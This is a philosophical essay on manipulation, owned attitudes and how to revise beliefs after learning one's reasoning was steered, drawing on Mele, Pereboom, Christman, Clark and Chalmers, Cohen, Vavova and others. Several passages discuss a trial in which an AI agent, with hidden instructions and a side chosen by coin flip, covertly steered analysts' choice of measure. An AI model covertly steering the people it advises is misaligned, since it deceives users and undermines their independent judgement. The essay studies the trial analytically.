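3. Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the action attractive.
4. Because of the change, either she can't bring herself to do anything else, or she can do so only by drawing on values that the manipulators gave her.

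Beth may not meet the first condition, since she presumably wanted to work late sometimes. The conditions better fit another of Mele's stories, in which an exceptionally kind woman wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. They don't cover the analysts, because Claude influenced their choice of methods, not their values.

Mele's condition requires only that an agent not have a bad history. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and can shed any of them at will. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but if she is, she could own her values without having a past.

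Owning a value is different from being responsible for acting on it. Talbert discusses a version of the story in which manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injured someone, Talbert thinks it would be reasonable to blame her, because she would be showing real ill will. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* takes the middle position that a sudden reversal of values may reduce blame without removing it. Either view could be right even if the values aren't Beth's own, because her victim has reason to resent her malice wherever it came from.

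One can also occur without the other when the manipulation is harmless. Mele describes Phil, who has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the belief that he does deserve them, and the next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny him credit for the work, although the surgeons implanted his belief that he deserves it.

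### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Defenders of a historical view have to explain why brainwashing prevents an attitude from being the agent's own when an ordinary upbringing doesn't. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, which Michael McKenna sets out in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, challenges anyone who thinks there is a relevant difference. In every case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts in character, approves of the desire that moves him, responds sensibly to reasons and can take moral ones into account, so he meets the conditions that many philosophers have thought sufficient for responsibility.

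1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by something like radio. They directly produce each of his mental states, moment by moment, including the reasoning that leads to the killing.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, but they can't control him afterwards. In the circumstances, the programming causes him to reason his way to the killing.
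3. Plum's family and community trained him to be equally selfish when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

Pereboom's first premise is that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. His other premises are that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. If all these premises are true, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither would anyone else be in a deterministic world.

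Pereboom's argument is about responsibility, but someone could adapt it to conclude that, if determinism is true, nobody's reasoning is ever their own. That conclusion is even harder to believe than Pereboom's. A student who works out the pendulum solution has done something that a student who copies it has not, even if the past fixed what both of them did. The word "own" is useful because it marks such differences. So at least one premise of the adapted argument must be wrong, and the replies to Pereboom help to identify it.

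McKenna rejects the first premise, but he argues only that it isn't clear that the remote-controlled Plum lacks responsibility. He begins with the fourth case, in which Plum is capable of remorse, pride and gratitude like anyone else. He thinks a reader with no settled view about determinism should leave open whether Plum is responsible in that case. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should leave it open in the first case too.

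Pereboom answers that an undecided reader should be willing to learn from clearer cases, and that the first case is clearer than the fourth. McKenna concedes that this argument has some force, but thinks examples from real life support the other side. He describes a woman who as a child watched a parent die slowly when chemotherapy was new and brutal, and who came to believe that life should not be wasted. She didn't choose the experience, but she sees it as a source of her autonomy, and few people would disagree.

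Other critics accept the first premise and look for a relevant difference between the cases. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the moment-by-moment control in the first case undermines Plum's ability to act intentionally at all. This seems a strong objection if the question is whose reasoning it is. A person who reasons reaches a conclusion because she accepts certain premises. If the neuroscientists produce every state separately, Plum's premises don't lead him to anything, just as one frame of a film doesn't cause the next. In the second case, his premises do lead him to his decision, and new information might have changed it.

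McKenna warns that this strategy only delays the problem, because Pereboom can always adjust the example. Pereboom did so in a later version, in which the neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum more selfish just before he starts to reason, and his reasoning then proceeds without further intervention. It is reasonable to say that this reasoning is Plum's own, but that the extra selfishness is not.

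Whether an induced conclusion can still be the agent's own depends on why manipulated people seem unfree. Sripada writes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that philosophers who think determinism rules out freedom say a manipulated person lacks ultimate control over what she does. Many of their opponents say instead that the manipulation has damaged the person's mental capacities. If they are right, an outsider who leaves someone's ability to reason intact has reduced her freedom less than it first appears.

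### The alienation test

John Christman's test is closer to everyday experience, because it concerns how a person would react to finding out where an attitude came from. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three things are true:

- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
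- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later put the test in terms of alienation. A person isn't autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would make her feel deeply alienated from it. Alienation is stronger than regret. She would feel constrained by the trait, as if by an outside force, and want to reject it and resist its effects. Christman's example is a woman devoted to revolutionary politics who discovers that she is devoted only because of a forgotten episode in which somebody kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt.

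She doesn't have to approve of the history, though. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman gives the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods his crotchety old teacher used. On the later test, his playing is his own as long as remembering the teacher doesn't make him want to be rid of it.

The two versions can disagree about Beth. Her love of philosophy fails the early test, because she would surely have resisted the brainwashers if she had seen what they were doing. The later test depends on how the new Beth reacts to learning what was done to her, and she may be grateful to the dean. Anyone who can implant a value can presumably implant satisfaction with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general problem for accounts that rely on reflection. A manipulated person's judgements about herself may be as tainted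 as her other judgements, and if each one needs a higher judgement to approve it, the series never ends.

Christman replies that the reflection must be free of anything that guarantees a particular result, such as drugs, torture, or an education that gave someone very little opportunity to raise questions. If the brainwashers made certain that Beth would be pleased, her being pleased does not count. This requirement also ends the series of judgements, because it applies to how she reflects, and she doesn't need to make a further judgement that she has met it.

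The reply works against the crudest manipulation, but Beth can't tell by reflecting whether her own reflection meets the requirement. Someone would have to find out what the brainwashers did. The requirement is also difficult to apply without disqualifying ordinary people. A woman whose parents taught her to value honesty will almost certainly approve of their teaching. Christman admits that the requirement needs refining, since everyone's self-reflection is distorted to some extent. Perhaps the best refinement is to ask whether she could still recognise a good objection to her upbringing if she heard one. Many people raised to be honest could, but Beth couldn't if the brainwashers had guaranteed her approval.

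Incidental circumstances can also affect the result, as Christman acknowledges. Beth might be furious if a gloating dean told her what he had done, but calm if a friend told her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, a review of a later book by Christman, describes a version that helps with this by considering her reactions in various situations and in light of her life story.

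But a steady reaction may not rule out alienation. *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity* distinguishes feeling alienated from being alienated, and allows that someone can be at odds with herself without feeling it. The new Beth may be in this position, since the brainwashers cut her off from conclusions that took her years to reach, and she doesn't miss those conclusions.

### Otto's notebook

Outside help can also become so much a part of how someone thinks that it is hard to say why it still counts as outside. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, use the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a shape on the screen and find out whether it will fit. Choosing and pressing the button to turn the shape 90 degrees takes about three-tenths of a second, compared with about a second to turn it in one's head.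 Clark and Chalmers argue that if something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it were done in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for her.

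Not everything a person can look up counts as her belief. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

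They are confident that the first three matter but unsure about the fourth, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Suppose that someone secretly changes "53rd" to "51st" in a good imitation of Otto's handwriting. The first three conditions still hold, and Otto will walk to the wrong street. Clark and Chalmers raise the question of a tampered notebook without settling it. If the first three conditions are enough for belief, the forger has changed what Otto believes before he even opens the notebook, much as a surgeon might by interfering with Inga's brain. If the fourth is also necessary, the false address is only misinformation until he reads and believes it.

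This is the dispute between structural and historical views again. The fourth condition makes belief depend on Otto's past, and without it belief depends mostly on how the notebook works for him now. The forged address seems to be Otto's belief in one sense, because it guides him as his other beliefs do, but not in another, because he had no chance to accept or reject it when it was added. Clark and Chalmers add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. The forger has arguably interfered with Otto more than a stranger interferes with a tourist by giving wrong directions.

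Because Otto trusts the notebook automatically, it resembles memory, but he also believes the forged entry. He would be safer if he checked each address against a map, but he would then be treating the notebook less like memory and more like a guidebook.

Clark and Chalmers think that other people can play the same role as the notebook if there is enough trust, reliance and accessibility, as in an unusually interdependent couple. Claude did not play that role for the analysts, who worked with it for about an hour on an unfamiliar problem. An assistant might come closer if someone had consulted it about everything for years and believed what it said. If it came close enough, any bias its maker had given it would be a bias in that person's own thinking as well as an outside influence on it.

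### Sound reasoning from planted premises

The German officers who expected the main invasion at Calais reasoned well from false reports about Patton's army. Their conclusion was a belief, but most accounts of what makes an attitude a person's own are about desires. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* objects that the idea of owning an attitude by approving of it from a higher level should extend to beliefs but doesn't. A man may hate believing that his brother is a thief, yet the belief may still be his own considered opinion. For beliefs, the nearest equivalent to approval is probably thinking that the evidence supports them.

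If we adapt Frankfurt's view in this way, the officer's conclusion was entirely his own, because he thought the evidence supported it and it fitted everything else he believed. The planted premise was also his own, for the same reasons.

Mele's condition doesn't disqualify the conclusion either, because the Allies left the officer's values alone and relied on his judgement. But Mele thinks that a person may not be acting autonomously when a swindler deceives her into investing her savings. Likewise, the officer could own his conclusion without fully governing himself when he kept his troops at Calais. Dworkin's requirement of independence is stricter, and the officer probably fails it, because the Allies manipulated his deliberation by choosing what he would reason from.

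Christman's test gives a mixed result. If the officer had learned about the dummy landing craft, he would have dropped the report of Patton's army at once and lost some or all of his confidence about Calais. But he would have done this because he had learned that the report was false, which is different from feeling alienated from it. Christman wants people to reflect on one thing at a time, so the officer could consider the report, which came from outside, separately from his own reasoning. He would have had no reason to disown his assumption that the main blow would come from the strongest force, or the step from there to Calais.

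The test is more informative when the planted premise is true. The woman whose friends secretly posted articles about alcohol and weight gain might be angry to learn of their plan but still accept what the articles said. Her belief would then be her own, like the piano playing, even though her friends had deliberately led her to it.

On Clark and Chalmers's view, a forged line in the notebook Otto uses as his memory may already be one of his beliefs, so he reasons from it without asking whether it is true. An officer who reads a report on his desk can question it before relying on it, because the report is evidence from outside his mind.

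These verdicts conflict less if we consider the premise and the reasoning separately. The officer did the reasoning, but from a premise the Allies supplied. The analysts were in a better position, because they could assess Claude's arguments for themselves. An analyst who understood the case for measuring yield per hectare, and would still accept it after hearing about the coin, can reasonably call the choice her own. That doesn't settle whether she should remain as confident in her result, which is a question about evidence.

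## What to believe on learning that one's reasoning was steered

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. Oxford students learned to distinguish analytic statements, which are true just because of what their words mean, from synthetic ones, which are true because of how the world is. "All bachelors are unmarried" seems to be analytic. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, argued that there are no analytic truths. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided that they were bad. But as he recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, most Harvard-trained philosophers of his generation reject the distinction, and he couldn't believe that this was an accident. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too.

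By most tests the belief was Cohen's own, since he had examined the arguments and accepted them. But he was disturbed that having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

### Cohen's argument

Cohen thought that religious and political beliefs raise the same problem. He imagined identical twins, separated at birth, who grow up as a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. When they meet, each knows the other's arguments already and has replies to them. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen turned this into a general argument, in which *p* is a belief that someone owes to her upbringing and *q* is a rival belief:

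1. If you know that you have no good reason to prefer *p* to *q*, it isn't rational to hold *p*.
2. You have no good reason to prefer *p* to *q* unless you can justifiably think that your grounds for *p* are better than other people's grounds for *q*.
3. Many people realise, or could easily come to realise, that they believe *p* rather than *q* because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds.
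4. So these people's beliefs are irrational.

Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it. The argument doesn't apply to every belief people get from their upbringing. Someone raised to think the earth is round would have thought it flat if her parents had taught her that, but she can point to overwhelming grounds for her view. Cohen also considered the reply that each community knows a deeper case for its own view than outsiders do. That is often true, but it doesn't help, because he could be fairly sure that Harvard had an equally deep case against the distinction.

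The third premise is the easiest to question. Cohen had studied Quine's arguments and found them bad, so perhaps he could say that his grounds were better. But he would then be relying on the judgement that Oxford had shaped.

### White and Vavova on irrelevant influences

A cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. In an example from *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports the belief, so "you only believe that because…" is not by itself a criticism.

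White also argues that when learning about an influence does give someone grounds for doubt, those grounds come from something else, such as disagreement. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) describes White's test case, in which Harvard has no graduate students but Cohen has good reason to think that any it did have would reject the distinction. White accepts that Cohen should still worry. But the likely explanation is that able philosophers can make a compelling case even for a false view, and White thinks this means the worry is still about disagreement.

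Vavova replies with a thought experiment. A woman watches a short video, reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people, and becomes convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that made them misread the data, but they can't tell her which video she saw. She would be foolish to answer, "Pets do help, and I believe that they do, so I must have seen the harmless video." This would be a bad answer even if nobody disagreed with her, just as widespread agreement in a country shouldn't reassure its citizens if a dictator had brainwashed them all.

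Vavova concludes that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Cohen had such a reason. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, both before and after his years at Oxford. If there is a right answer about the distinction, one of the universities was leading most of its students to the wrong answer, and only the disputed arguments suggested that Harvard was the one doing so. But if Quine had been unusually charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer dull, Cohen could have suspected that Quine's charisma had swayed Harvard's students, and kept his belief.

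Ronald Dworkin took the more relaxed view that someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that her upbringing led her to it. Vavova objects that this would make even the most damning evidence irrelevant. If a woman learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt the belief, even though the hypnotist's work has nothing to do with Maine.

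White and Vavova both think an influence matters only if it indicates a likely mistake, so their views are closer than they first appear. But Vavova's account is more useful for hidden influence, because a successful campaign may leave nobody who disagrees.

### A teacher, a coin and a propagandist

To decide how far to revise a belief, it helps to compare how likely the outsider was to promote it if it was true with how likely if it was false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds of the belief by the ratio of these two probabilities. The table applies the rule to three invented cases. In each, the person would think the claim 50 per cent likely without the outsider, and knows only that the outsider promoted it.

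| Outsider | Promotes the claim if it is true | Promotes it if it is false | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent teacher | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Adviser assigned a side by coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hostile propagandist | 30% | 60% | 33% |

Learning that a teacher caused the belief gives her pupil no reason to abandon it, as White would expect. The teacher's kindness doesn't explain why, since Cohen's tutors presumably wished him well too, yet they might have taught him the distinction whether or not it was sound.

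If a coin flip decided which measure an analyst's adviser would recommend, she should ignore the mere fact that it recommended yield per hectare. She didn't necessarily choose badly, because both measures in the analyst trial were defensible. But she should doubt her estimate of the service's benefits if the other measure would have given a very different one.

Discovering that a propagandist promoted a claim can make it rational to believe the claim less than before the propaganda. A German officer who discovered in June 1944 that General Patton's army was an invention should have thought a landing at Calais less likely than he did before he heard of the army, because the Allies would hardly have drawn attention to Calais if they had planned to land there. But propagandists also use true claims when these suit them. One who promoted whatever was useful, regardless of its truth, would be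 no more informative than the coin.

### Mr Truetemp

In 1990 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined an influence that always produces true beliefs. A surgeon secretly puts a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer says that he doesn't know it.

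*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* explains that the case is a problem for process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On that view, Truetemp would count as knowing the temperature. The article suggests that he lacks intellectual virtues such as curiosity and conscientiousness, but that the surgeon is at fault, because the device also stops Truetemp from wondering.

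Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, agrees that Truetemp seems to lack knowledge but thinks this impression may mislead us. In his view, people judge such cases by comparing them with familiar ways of forming beliefs, such as seeing, and Truetemp's way is too strange to match any. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, gives a better defence of reliabilism. The device only puts a thought into Truetemp's head, and the thought becomes a belief only if he accepts it. Accepting puzzling, intrusive thoughts without question is an unreliable habit, even if the thoughts happen to be true, so his belief may not come from a reliable process.

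Intuitions about the Truetemp case shouldn't carry too much weight, because they are themselves open to irrelevant influences. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people's verdicts on the case depended on which other examples they had read first. They were less willing to say that Truetemp knew the temperature if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge.

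Whether or not Truetemp knows the temperature, his case shows that being reliable is different from having reasons. His thoughts about the temperature are accurate, but he has no reason to trust them. The analysts had good reasons for their choices, but a coin flip determined which reasons they heard most about. If the surgeon shows Truetemp the device and its record of accuracy, he has a reason to keep trusting his thoughts. If he learns only that somebody put something in his head, he should check a thermometer, because a device that was always off by 20 degrees might feel the same.

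### Filtered evidence

Unlike Truetemp, someone steered by argument has facts to think about. These may all be true, but the outsider chose which ones to mention. Yudkowsky (2007) explains why this matters in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin is biased towards heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

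Each head doubles the odds that the bias is towards heads, and each tail halves them. This gives very different answers for different rules of selection:

- Suppose the speaker decided in advance to report those three flips, however they landed. The three heads raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.
- Suppose she always reports three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three. The listener learns only that there were at least three. This happens 99.7 per cent of the time with a coin biased towards heads and 70.1 per cent of the time with the other coin, so the probability rises only to 59 per cent.
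- Suppose she reports every head and never mentions tails. Then the other seven flips were tails. Three doublings and seven halvings give odds of 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent.

The same true sentence can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the rule used to select it. People who ignore that rule make the mistake of working in what *Updating Probabilities* (2014) calls a "naive space", a list of possibilities that leaves out how the information reached them. Including the rule gives the right answer, but people often don't know which rule was used or how likely each possible rule is.

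The same reasoning applies to an adviser. Suppose an analyst is 50 per cent confident that yield per hectare is the better measure, and an adviser argues for it. If the adviser used its own judgement and is right 80 per cent of the time, her confidence should rise to 80 per cent. If a coin flip decided which measure the adviser would argue for, the fact that it argued for yield per hectare is no evidence, and she should stay at 50. If she thinks these two possibilities equally likely, she should move to 65.

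The agent in the trial was slightly more informative than a coin toss, because it had hidden instructions to change its recommendation if the data clearly favoured the other option. If the data were that clear in one case out of five, it would recommend the better option in all of those cases and in half of the others, or 60 per cent of the time. Its recommendation should therefore raise her confidence to 60 per cent.

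The contents of an argument can still be good evidence. If a biased adviser points out that half the farms kept no record of their costs, the analyst can check this, and it counts against measuring yield per dollar spent no matter who mentioned it. She should also notice what the adviser left out. An adviser determined to win will usually use its best points, so if those are weak, there are probably no strong ones. She could ask what it would have argued if the coin had landed the other way, and compare the two cases. Yudkowsky notes that courts work on a similar theory, since each side has a motive to bring out what the other would leave out.

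Ignoring every argument from a biased source would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that people can use a source's bias as an excuse to dismiss any evidence they dislike. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding more of them from her, so the facts he presents still count as evidence.

### Evidence about one's own reliability

An outsider may affect how well someone reasons, as well as the information she reasons from. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a junior doctor who prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep makes it more likely that he has misjudged the symptoms, so he should be less confident until he has rechecked his thinking, even though he has learned nothing new about the patient's disease. Philosophers call such information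 higher-order evidence.

In another of Christensen's examples, a man is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not fierce, and he concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. He then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people almost always get such easy logic puzzles wrong, though they feel normal. If the other 20 per cent nearly always get them right, he should be only about 20 per cent confident in his answer. A friend who had no coffee can remain certain of the same answer, even though she knows everything he knows about the puzzle and the drug.

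The man had to give up a right answer to be cautious. If he was one of the people the drug doesn't affect, he had also proved that answer with perfect logic. Christensen thinks even a perfect reasoner would have to give up a conclusion she had proved if she got strong but misleading evidence that someone had drugged her.

In *Disagreement*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen emphasises that the doubt is about a person's reliability, not her rationality. The German officers reasoned rationally about Calais, but their reasoning was unreliable because it rested on false reports.

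It is harder to say how much confidence someone should lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who is sure she has identified the right person, then learns that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, especially under stress. If studies showed that witnesses who felt 95 per cent sure were right 70 per cent of the time, she could sensibly start at 70 per cent and adjust if, say, she had an unusually good view. An analyst who feels certain that the agent didn't sway her is in a similar position. At least 84 per cent of the choices that matched the agent's lean depended on that lean, and many other analysts may have felt just as certain.

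Sometimes no answer is stable. Christensen imagines a neurologist who puts on a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. Because she trusts the device, believing that her brain isn't in that state gives her reason to think that it is, and believing that it is gives her reason to think that it isn't.

### Who checks the checker?

A person who looks for signs of steering has to use her judgement, which the outsider may also have steered. If she must check her judgement before relying on it, she will never finish, because each check relies on her judgement too. Vavova considers a stricter rule, under which people should lose confidence in a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White suspects that worries like Cohen's depend on such a rule, and objects that it leads to doubt about nearly everything.

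Vavova agrees, so she requires evidence that a mistake is likely, not just possible. She compares two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that we might all be brains in vats, with a machine producing our experiences. In the other, the friend confesses that yesterday she flipped a coin to decide whether to put you in a vat, which, unlike the first remark, gives you a new reason to worry.

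This stops the regress in ordinary cases, but it may leave someone who has been thoroughly steered with no reason ever to doubt her beliefs. Vavova imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic–synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge by, so her principle wouldn't require him to revise anything. By the same reasoning, the more thoroughly someone has been steered, the less she can draw on to find independent evidence of it. Vavova says only that her principle doesn't settle what to believe in cases of such total error, which doesn't mean that the person is right to be confident.

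Schoenfield (2022) doubts that reasoning aimed at truth can tell us when to give in to doubt. If she is right, such reasoning can't justify giving up a belief after a sleepless night while ignoring the possibility that we are brains in vats. Most people will go on treating the two cases differently, and Vavova's distinction between likely and merely possible mistakes describes fairly well how they do it.

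A fallible check can still be useful if it would probably turn out differently when someone's reasoning has been steered. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that hers was. She goes over her reasoning and finds nothing wrong. If she would find nothing wrong 95 per cent of the time whether or not she had been steered, the chance is still 20 per cent. She then asks a friend, who would notice steering 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there was none. If the friend finds nothing wrong, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

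But suppose anyone who steered her had an even chance of also reaching the friend, who would then be no better than she is at noticing. The friend's reassurance then lowers the chance only to about 13 per cent. German officers who consulted colleagues about Calais would have had this problem if the colleagues had read the same false reports. Similarly, asking a second copy of a language model is a poor way to check whether training has biased the first, because both copies have the same weights.

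A written record can help if the woman made it before the influence began and nobody has altered it since. Even then, the influence may affect how she reads it. The students who saw resort commercials first read neutral descriptions as favouring the resort they already preferred, and she might read her old notes the same way. A check that needs little interpretation is safer. Truetemp can read a thermometer, and the analyst can rerun her estimate with the measure that the agent argued against.
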